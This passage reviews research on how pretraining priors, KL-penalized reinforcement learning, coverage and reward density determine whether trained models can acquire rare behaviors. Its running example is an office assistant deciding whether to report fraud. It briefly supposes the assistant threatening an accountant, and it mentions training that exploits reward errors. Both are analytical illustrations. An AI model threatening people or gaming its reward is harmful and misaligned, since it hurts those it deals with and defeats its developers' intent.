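The same method did worse with a simulated robot arm, failing to generalize to five held-out tabletop tasks after training on 45 others. Yet it learned to reach hidden targets, also a new reward, when the targets lay in places it had visited while exploring. It could handle new rewards as long as they required familiar behavior. Grigsby and colleagues also note that agents of this kind tend to collapse onto a narrow range of behavior when they gather their own data, which is why the researchers rewarded theirs for exploring.

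### What live attempts and reweighting recover

The family can contain a good policy and still score poorly if the regression gives the wrong z. Sikchi and colleagues tested for this by searching over z with live attempts. Their main method, LoLA, starts from the fitted z, runs the policy for each of several nearby vectors over a fixed number of steps, and moves towards the vectors that earned more reward. It changes only the few hundred entries of z, not the millions of network weights.

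With LoLA, scores rose within 20 episodes by about 10% for simple simulated bodies and about 40% for a simulated humanoid, so the pretrained model already contained better policies. LoLA relies on resetting the simulator to previously visited states, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. A second method that needs no resets eventually did about as well on the simple bodies, though its scores sometimes fell before improving.

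Updating all of the policy's weights went much worse. On the humanoid, every such method lost the pretrained skills within a few steps and did not recover them quickly. In Jeen's experiments, no method consistently beat its own starting score after 250,000 live steps, and agents pretrained on a small log of random actions and then trained on a full exploratory log did no better than agents trained from scratch on the full log.

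Searching over z can only find policies already in the family, though. In the delivery example with two features, each policy trades speed against distance the same way whether or not anyone is nearby. Live attempts would show that people get startled, and the search might settle on a lower speed overall, but no z makes the robot slow down specifically for people.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) improves z without live attempts. Ordinary regression fits best where the log has the most entries, which may not be the region that matters most for the task. In the paper's example, a ring-shaped space has a log that is dense near the inner edge and sparse further out. Ordinary regression blurred three test rewards there, one shaped like a cross, although the features were rich enough to represent them.

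Their method estimates how much more often π_z would visit each logged state and action than the log does. It uses this ratio, w_z, to estimate how much reward the policy would earn:

J(z) = average over the log of w_z(s, a) × (r(s, a) − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward. The method then adjusts z to raise J, penalizing extreme weights and large departures from the original fit. On 16 tasks with exploratory logs, the average score rose about 6%, from 592.5 to 627.2. On eight harder sets of maze and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.47, but that gain disappears without one puzzle, where success went from 0 to 0.14. The method sets w_z to zero for anything absent from the log, so it can make better use of rare behavior but can't add missing behavior.

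### Imitation that loses the demonstrator's own actions

Plain imitation can also lose rare actions that the demonstrator does take, because a short log may not include them. Suppose an office assistant asks before acting in 10% of awkward cases, and the log contains ten such cases. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that asking never appears. If it doesn't appear, the simplest form of behavior cloning gives it a probability of zero, because it sets each action's probability to its share of the log. In reinforcement learning that samples from this policy, asking is then never sampled or rewarded.

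Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, propose averaging over all the demonstrators who could have produced the log, with more weight on those who make it likely. If every possible demonstrator is equally probable beforehand, the two approaches come down to simple formulas:

Plain imitation: T(s, a) / T(s)

Posterior average: (T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

T(s) is the number of times the situation occurs in the log, T(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrator responded with action a, and A is the number of possible actions. With three actions, the probability of asking is now 1/13, or about 8%. The full method mixes this policy with plain imitation, which lowers it to about 2.6% in the example, or one attempt in 39.

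The formula helps much less with the log of 10,000 office decisions in which nobody ever stopped and reported, where it gives reporting a probability of 1 in 10,003. This is reasonable, since a long log without an action is good evidence that the demonstrator doesn't take it. The method therefore protects behavior that is missing because the log was too short, but helps little with behavior the demonstrators really never engaged in.

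For problems with a finite number of situations and actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixed policy keeps plain imitation's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor. Ignoring logarithms, it also needs only about A + H times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce one of the demonstrator's rarer actions, where H is the number of steps in the task. No method with the same performance guarantee can reduce this factor much below A. Adding random actions everywhere would also remove the zero probabilities, but it makes the policy worse in situations where the log already shows clearly what to do. The noise therefore has to be very small, and rare actions remain rare.

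Robot movements are continuous, so counting them doesn't work. The researchers train a group of networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations. They then add noise to the demonstrated actions, matching the amount to how much the networks disagree about what the demonstrator would do, and train the policy to imitate these noisy actions.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the two kinds of pretraining initially gave similar success rates, 22.2% for plain imitation and 23.5% for the posterior version. A second network was then trained on 2,000 live attempts per task to predict which actions lead to success. At test time, the policy proposed several actions and the second network selected one. Success rose to 36.3% with plain imitation and to 63.4% with the posterior version. Adding the same amount of noise in every situation gave 47.6%.

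A much smaller test on a physical robot arm showed the same pattern. After ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot and 100 live attempts, plain imitation improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the posterior version improved from 7 to 13.

A test on a simulated lifting task indicates that the posterior policy's advantage came mainly from giving the judge a wider range of actions to choose from, rather than from better exploration. When the posterior policy proposed the actions at test time, success was about the same whether the judge had been trained on plain imitation's attempts (82.7%) or on the posterior policy's own (81.3%). When plain imitation supplied both the attempts and the proposals, success was 68.1%. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the same change would help language models.

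## The pretrained language model as a starting distribution over behavior

The argument's first premise is that pretraining reproduces the behavior in its data. Given a prompt x, a base model assigns each possible response y a probability π₀(y | x), the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. This distribution over responses is the model's behavior prior. The pretraining loss is lowest when the prior matches the frequencies in the data.

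How much the prior constrains the finished model depends on the later training. For one common kind of reinforcement learning, an exact formula describes this dependence.

### Reward with a penalty for change

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model π moves away from a reference model π₀. Training then maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

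The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π₀. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without such a penalty, training can settle on a few odd responses that score well only because of errors in the reward.

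An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few steps.

1. Fix a prompt, and add a multiplier λ to enforce the rule that the probabilities sum to 1.
2. At the optimum, a tiny change in any π(y) makes no difference, so R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant.
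4. Taking exponentials gives the result, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The new probability is the old one times a factor that depends only on the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that this optimum is unique, because any other policy q achieves an objective value lower by exactly β · KL(q ‖ π\*).

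Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. If the rewarded response starts with probability p, it ends with

p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

| Starting probability | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.99998 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always gives a response with starting probability p incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p). At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 for a response that starts at one in ten thousand, so a reward of 1 just outweighs it. For a response that starts at one in a hundred million, the penalty is 1.84, which exceeds the reward. Halving β reduces this penalty to 0.92, and training then favors the response. The penalty grows slowly, by about 2.3β for each further factor of ten in rarity. If p is exactly zero, however, the penalty is infinite at every β, which makes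 zero probability a hard limit. A larger reward or a smaller β can overcome a probability that is tiny but not zero.

The π₀ in the formula is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning rather than the base model, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Developers who can write examples of a rare behavior can therefore fine-tune on them to raise its starting probability before applying the reward.

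### Pretraining as a Bayesian prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the pretrained model as the prior, exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as an approximation to the posterior.

In the simplest case, β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, and π\* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose a base model writes reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and readers would find A inoffensive with probability 10% and B with probability 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.09 for each reply, so the trained model gives each one half the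 time. B is nine times as likely to be inoffensive, but this only offsets its lower probability under the base model.

The analogy has limits. The "evidence" is what the developers want, and they can make it as strong as they like by lowering β. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view does not yet explain some regularities in real training runs and offers little help in choosing settings such as β. The analogy is exact only when each action has a single possible result, as when a model adds a token to a text. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the environment responds at random, the exact posterior would also make favorable responses from the environment more likely. The optimal policy is then the closest approximation to that posterior that leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged.

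The Bayesian reading also shows how a bias can remain after training that achieves a perfect score. Dymetman shows that if the reward is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, π\* approaches the base model conditioned on success as β approaches zero. In that limit, unacceptable responses have zero probability, and acceptable ones keep their relative probabilities. In one of his examples, a base model gives five responses the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are acceptable. Their probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The second response is still 2.2 times as likely as the first because both receive the same reward. Similarly, if an office assistant is rewarded only for not hiding a fraud, the relative odds that it raises the fraud tactfully or threatens the accountant still come from the pretraining data.

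In practice, training may not reach the conditioned distribution, because a network usually can't represent it exactly and can only approximate it. Dymetman compares two approximations. The first produces acceptable responses 93% of the time and keeps them in their original proportions. The second produces acceptable responses 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. With a small enough β, the second scores higher. Lowering the penalty to reach a rare response can therefore remove most of the variety in the model's responses.

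If there is no penalty, the prior drops out of the objective. The best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and if several responses tie, any mixture of them is equally good. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long reasoning leaves the penalty out. The base model still matters there, because the formula describes only the best policy, not how to reach it. Training has to find that policy by drawing samples, and the first samples come from the base model.

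### Effective support

The support of a distribution is everything to which it gives a probability above zero. For a language model, the support contains almost every possible text. At each step the network computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite response has a positive probability too. Strictly speaking, the hard limit in the table above therefore never applies to a standard language model, unlike the simplest form of behavior cloning in the previous section, which gave zero probability to any action missing from a short log.

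One exception comes from how people run the model. Many sampling programs discard the least likely tokens at each step, for instance by keeping only the top tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If every version of a behavior depends on a discarded token, the behavior has a probability of exactly zero, and reinforcement learning on those samples will never reward it. Developers can remove this limit by changing the sampling settings.

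A positive probability may still be too small to matter. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore define access by a threshold. They count a prompt as accessible if the total probability of all acceptable responses to it, s, exceeds some small number ε. The total matters because any particular wording is rare. A given 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ even if each token has a probability of one half, but there may be an enormous number of ways to say the same thing.

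If each sample has probability s of being acceptable, the chance of at least one acceptable response in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 8,192 samples, a behavior with a probability of one in ten thousand appears at least once 56% of the time, and one with a probability of one in a hundred million less than 0.01% of the time. A model's effective support is the set of responses likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples, so it depends on the sampling budget as well as the model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) similarly defines "off-support" by low starting likelihood rather than zero likelihood.

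This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a behavior. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 samples contain no examples of it, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. By the formula above, a rewarded response at that upper limit would have a probability of 0.89 after ideal training with β = 0.1. A behavior that nobody has seen in the base model could therefore become the trained model's usual behavior.

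But training must first find it. As in Olmo 3's training, a prompt on which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing under several common algorithms, according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, saw training stall for this reason. With eight attempts per prompt, a response with a probability of one in ten thousand appears on about one prompt in 1,250, while one with a probability of one in a hundred million appears on about one in 12.5 million. So the cost of rarity is much steeper in samples than in the penalty: a response ten times as rare takes ten times as many samples to find. (Rewards for partial progress can sometimes get around this, as Clay and colleagues show.)

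### Best-of-N sampling and the coverage profile

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a reward with a pretrained model. The model writes N responses, a checker scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. No weights change, so the method directly measures what the model can already produce. Researchers also use it to predict how well reinforcement learning will work.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a base model needs for Best-of-N to work. They compare the model π̂ with a target distribution π, which might be an ideal assistant, and define the coverage profile:

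Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, when y is drawn from π

It is the share of the target's responses that the model is at most 1/N as likely to produce as the target is. A low value is good. If the model is 1/50 as likely as the target to produce a response, it needs roughly 50 times as many samples to produce that response.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is sufficient for Best-of-N to work well. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M · log(1/ε) samples bring the expected reward to within Cov_M + ε of the target's, for rewards between 0 and 1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples. A low coverage profile is also necessary in the worst case, because for every N there is some reward on which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. They make a weaker claim about reinforcement learning, which is that there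 is good evidence it can fail without coverage, but nobody knows the minimum it requires.

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −log π̂(y | x) over responses in the data. Cross-entropy equals KL(π ‖ π̂) plus a constant that does not depend on the model, so both rank models in the same order. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π̂), while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio is large, so two models with the same KL divergence can have very different coverage profiles.

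Suppose a target assistant always gives the one right response, which is routine help on 90% of prompts and stopping to report a problem on the other 10%. Model A gives the right response one time in 20 on both kinds of prompt. Model B always gives the right response on the routine prompts, but on the others it reports the problem only once in ten trillion attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
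| KL divergence from the target | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Success with 1 sample | 5% | 90% |
| Success with 100 samples | 99.4% | 90% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.10 |

Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish these models, and B looks far better on a test with one sample per prompt. Only the coverage profile shows that B is missing a whole kind of behavior and that A is the better starting point for later training.

The two measures are still related. Chen and colleagues prove that

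Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

so a model with a small enough divergence must have good coverage. For the models in the table, with N = 100, the bound is 0.83, which says little about either. Read the other way, and ignoring constants, it says that getting within ε of the target takes at most about exp(KL/ε) samples. With a divergence of 3 and ε = 0.1, that is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Model A gets that close with about 45 samples and model B with just one, but B would need trillions of samples to do much better than 90%. The bound has to allow for the worst case, and the researchers show that for some pairs of models it is nearly exact.

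The bound on the number of samples also becomes weaker as responses get longer. The divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length, and the bound grows exponentially. In an experiment with paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues made 6% of the problems too hard for the network to learn. When they increased the number of intermediate steps from 8 to 24, the divergence grew in proportion, but the coverage profile stayed about the same. On most of the hard problems, the divergence grows with the length of the path, but each failure counts only once in the coverage profile.

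### Whether pretraining preserves rare behavior

Chen and colleagues prove that minimizing the pretraining loss largely guarantees good coverage of the data, which supports the first premise. If a model gives a document less than 1/N of its true probability, the loss on that document is at least log N higher than it would be with the true probability. A model that did this to many documents could not have the lowest loss. The guarantee improves with more data and, unlike guarantees for cross-entropy, does not have to get worse as documents get longer. The proof assumes that the network can represent the data distribution.

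However, the guarantee is an average over the data, so it can hold even when a model misses very rare behavior. Suppose one document in a million shows an assistant reporting a fraud, and training uses half a million documents. There is a 61% chance that none of them shows it, in which case a model that only copies frequencies would give reporting a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the true distribution would be infinite, while its coverage profile would be at most one in a million. Chen and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that cross-entropy penalizes such omissions too heavily, which is fair if the aim is to do well on typical prompts. But if the rare behavior is the value a developer wants, the coverage profile penalizes its absence too little.

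Rare behavior can also disappear when it is present in the data, as their main experiment shows. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to write paths through layered graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers with four nodes each. In two of those layers the path could go through either an even-numbered or an odd-numbered node, so there were four valid paths. The training data always chose one of them by a rule:

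- In 90% of graphs, the data chose even nodes in even-numbered layers and odd nodes in odd-numbered ones.
- In the other 10%, it did the opposite.

A calculation over half of the graph's nodes determined which rule applied, but it was too hard for the network to learn. The network first trained on an equal mixture of both rules and a third group of graphs with randomly chosen paths, then for 50,000 steps on the 90/10 mixture.

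The divergence from the data fell throughout training. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, because the network later reduced its loss by fitting the common rule better at the expense of the rare one. The best starting point for Best-of-N was a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from the middle of training, when the network handled both rules about equally well. For small N, the divergence and the coverage profile predicted success about equally well, but for large N the coverage profile was clearly the better predictor.

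The researchers designed this task to produce the effect, so it isn't evidence of how often large models lose rare behavior this way. But the setup resembles a plausible problem with values. If most people in the data respond to a situation one way and a minority respond another way, and the model can't tell from the prompt which response will follow, the model may lose the minority response with more training. In that case, the first premise holds for common behavior but fails for some of the rare behavior that a developer may later want to reward.

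Chen and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a tournament between checkpoints. Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly for web text, since it depends on the unknown true probability of each document. Instead, they compare each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this picked better starting points for Best-of-N than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

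### What the coverage principle assumes

Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data already covers the later task, meaning that it contains successful responses with at least some minimum probability. They say there is "little hope" of good coverage otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for explaining why pretraining helps with mathematics or programming, but it excludes the difficult case when the question is whether a model can acquire values that its data lacks.

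Even when the data contains the behavior, the guarantee weakens as the behavior gets rarer. If a tenth of the responses in the data are successful, a coverage error of ε on the data becomes an error of up to 10ε on the task, and the number of samples needed also rises tenfold. If only one in a million is successful, the error can be up to a million times larger, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the model covers the data almost perfectly.

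The theorem compares whole responses word for word, so it also doesn't imply that behavior missing from the data is missing from the model. A model trained on many resignation letters, audit reports and polite emails may give a reasonable probability to a polite email that reports a fraud, even if the data contains no such email. Chen and colleagues call a measure of coverage that would account for this "semantic coverage" and leave it to future work.

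### Coverage by a log and coverage by a model

The coverage profile resembles the concentrability coefficient from the theory of learning from fixed logs. Both divide how often something occurs under a target distribution by how often it occurs under another distribution, but they are used to answer different questions.

| | Concentrability coefficient | Coverage profile |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A log | A model |
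| How it combines the ratios | Takes the largest | Counts the share that are at least N |
| What good coverage provides | Evidence about where an action leads | Responses that appear often enough to be rewarded |

A log can cover an action that a model trained on it does not. In the graph experiment, a tenth of the examples followed the rarer rule, so the log contained plenty of evidence about it, but the network's output followed that rule less and less. A model can also cover an action that is missing from the log. In the office log, nobody ever stopped and reported, so the coefficient for reporting is infinite. A language model might still write such a report once in 5,000 attempts, and if a grader can recognize a good report, that rate is often sufficient for training to make such reports common.

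But if the grader can't judge a report just by reading it, the report gives the developer no evidence about which reward to assign, even if the model writes one in half of its attempts.

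## Whether reinforcement learning can teach behavior the base model never produces

The argument's second premise is that later training mostly reweights what the pretrained model already produces. The formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model supports this, since it only rescales that model's probabilities. But the formula doesn't show whether training can, in practice, reach a behavior that never appears in thousands of samples. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

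### Evidence that training only sharpens the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

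When given one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. Given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, an effect known as sharpening.

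A base model that succeeds once in hundreds of attempts may just have been lucky, because a checker that compares only the final number also accepts guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. Of the 25 grade-school problems they checked, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, as did 5 of the 6 competition problems. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) interprets the same curves differently, arguing that rewarding right answers mainly makes the reasoning behind them correct more often, which pass@k can miss.

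Wu and colleagues compared successes question by question, with more than a thousand attempts at each question in their main comparisons. One of the models they tested was ProRL, a small model. Its developers ran reinforcement learning for unusually long, took measures to keep its attempts varied, and argued that this lets a model solve new problems. Of 3,404 questions, one version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved (gains) and never solved 175 that its base model did (losses). An earlier version had 36 gains and 163 losses. Chance affects whether a very rare success shows up in a given sample, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

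Most of ProRL's improvement was in reliability. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, it succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for its base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored higher than its base model with one attempt (28% to 4%) but lower with 1,024 (30% to 40%). On three other kinds of puzzle, it stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts, so training does sometimes add solutions. Such gains may not last. In a separate training run, Wu and colleagues found that on two benchmarks the model could solve more problems partway through than before training, but fewer by the end.

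The lost solutions could matter for values when developers train in stages. If the first stage rewards programming and happens to make a rare behavior ten times rarer, a later stage that rewards that behavior will need about ten times as many samples to produce it.

### Curricula and earlier training

Ordinary training gets nothing from prompts on which every attempt fails, so it neglects the very problems that would extend a model's reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this with a three-step cycle, which they run three times:

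1. Sample each problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. Pick 20 problems near the edge of what the model can do, half of them unsolved, and have the model imitate a teacher's solutions to them.
3. Run reinforcement learning on a range of problems that is hard but still yields some successes.

Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is only a partial answer to the sharpening argument, because a teacher supplied solutions to problems that the model couldn't solve. But the method needed at most 60 of these solutions per model.

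Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, dispute that reinforcement learning causes sharpening. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. For a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@32 fell slightly only when the model had first imitated worked solutions to the same questions, so they conclude that the imitation stage causes sharpening. However, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics, and in some of their tests the base model overtook the trained one only after more than 32 attempts. Thirty-two attempts may therefore be too few to settle the disagreement.

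They also found that reinforcement learning helped the small model much less on harder, competition-style problems. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Pretraining the small model on an additional 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, made its gain much larger.

### What a low starting probability costs

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyze how much training reinforcement learning needs, depending on the base model. In their setup, each prompt has one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k. The outcome reward is 1 for exactly that response and 0 for any other. Training changes only the network's last layer. The theorems assume that some setting of this layer scores the correct next token at least γ higher than every other token whenever the response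 so far is correct.

If the base model gives the correct response with probability at least α, training can raise that probability to 1 − ε on average with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored responses, ignoring logarithms. The 1/α is the cost of finding a success. A model that merely guesses has α = 1/kᴺ, and its cost grows exponentially with the length of the response.

How far training can lower the average error depends on the prompts where the model is weakest. Suppose the model starts with a 10% chance of giving the correct response on 95% of prompts, and picks tokens at random on the other 5%. Lowering the error rate to 6% takes relatively few tries, because training can ignore the second group. Lowering it to 4% requires solving some of that group, which takes on the order of 10²⁰ tries if responses are 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 10 tokens.

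Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier. They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that relies on a base model and outcome rewards can avoid it. Better pretraining methods don't remove it either, because in the worst case any model pretrained on too few examples to reach a low error by itself still guesses on some prompts.

A process reward scores each step, so a model can keep the steps that are right and retry only the one that failed. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million. If a checker looks at each step before the model goes on, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes about 40 tries.

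| Chance of getting each step right | Whole attempts per success | Single steps tried per success, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 8 | 22 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 million | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 10²⁰ | 200 |

In the theorems, process rewards reduce the amount of training needed in the worst case from about kᴺ to about N·k. With process rewards, the base model also needs only to give each correct next step a reasonable probability when the earlier steps are right, rather than produce the whole response. An office assistant that never reports a fraud on its own might still write a sensible next sentence if someone else had begun the report.

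Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the difference between outcome and process rewards with a small simulation. On 4 of 32 types of prompt, the correct response had a starting probability below 10⁻¹². Outcome rewards left that probability at practically zero for all four, while process rewards raised the average across them.

The theorems assume a checker that always judges unfinished answers correctly, and few real tasks have one. But they also assume that only one response is correct, which makes them too pessimistic about values, because a warning can be phrased in many ways.

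### Starting probability and partial credit, tested directly

Clay and colleagues set the starting probability of a target behavior, then tested the effect of reinforcement learning. In their first task, a model had to produce a specific movie quote about life and a box of chocolates. They used four models, each in three versions. They left the first version unmodified, trained the second to imitate a set of movie quotes in which the target made up 20% of the examples, and trained the third to make the target less likely, which lowered the target's probability to about zero.

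The reward was sparse, meaning a response earned nothing unless it contained the exact quote. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained it.

| Model | Unmodified: before → after | After imitation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

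All four suppressed models stayed at 0%. Even Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made no visible progress for about 40 training steps before improving rapidly. Qwen3-8B never produced the quote unaided, so it never earned a reward. Imitation alone raised its rate to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then produced the remaining gain.

A dense reward gives partial credit, here based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quote. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at 0%. Partial credit also weakens the incentive to produce the exact quote, because a near miss scores almost as well. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that had imitated the quote produced it less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

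The second task was a competition problem that asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. For the dense reward, a larger model graded five steps of this derivation, with more credit for the later ones. All five steps together earned 0.6, as did the answer 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice. The correct answer earned 1.

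| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After imitation | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With partial credit, the unmodified model overtook the model that had imitated a solution, and some of its derivations took a different route from that solution. Starting probability clearly isn't the only factor, because under a sparse reward the probability of the quote rose from 3.52% to 99.9%, while that of this answer rose from 3.92% to only 10.2%.

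Clay and colleagues found that partial credit greatly helped models that already succeeded between 0.3% and 4% of the time, but in both tasks every model that started at zero stayed there. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors with "vanishing support" in the base model.

Under the dense reward, the suppressed model's average score in the mathematics task rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five steps or for answering 118. The model had apparently relearned much of the derivation without ever giving the answer it had been trained to avoid. Because earlier training had worked directly against that answer, this case differs from one in which the behavior is simply missing from the data.

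Clay and colleagues also trained models with random numbers as rewards. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, this improved a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics. The same training cut Olmo 3's accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards favor no particular answer, so they tend to reinforce whatever answer a model already gives most often, right or wrong. With 10,000 varied prompts, random rewards broadly damaged Olmo 3's abilities. The Qwen result shows that a model can improve after training without learning anything from the reward.

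### How new strategies form from existing parts

Researchers usually can't know whether a strategy was in a model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language of rewriting rules and pretraining a network on nothing else. One rule lets the network replace dff with b. The pretraining data contained long chains of single steps, but never two steps merged into one.

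During reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have taken more than 256 tokens, so the network needed shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

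Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify every step. Early successes consisted almost entirely of single steps. Merged steps became common later and overtook the single ones after about 12,500 training iterations. For example, the network would replace bae with a directly, instead of first turning ae into c and then bc into a. Once the network had found such a shortcut, it reused it on other problems.

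This doesn't contradict the base-model barrier, which describes a worst case. Sixty percent of the training problems could be solved in a single step, so the model received rewards from the start. Practice on easier problems had probably made the parts of the harder solutions more likely, so the model didn't have to produce a complete solution purely by luck.

For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues had the network imitate its own successful attempts. The network improved faster at first and then leveled off. A successful attempt can contain invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies those too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it makes a step less likely if that step is more common in failed attempts at the same problem than in successful ones.

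Pretraining data still determined whether shortcuts appeared. When the pretraining chains seldom contained several reductions in a row, merged steps never reliably emerged. Raising the total number of reductions without placing them one after another didn't help, because the pretraining data had to show reductions as parts of a longer procedure.

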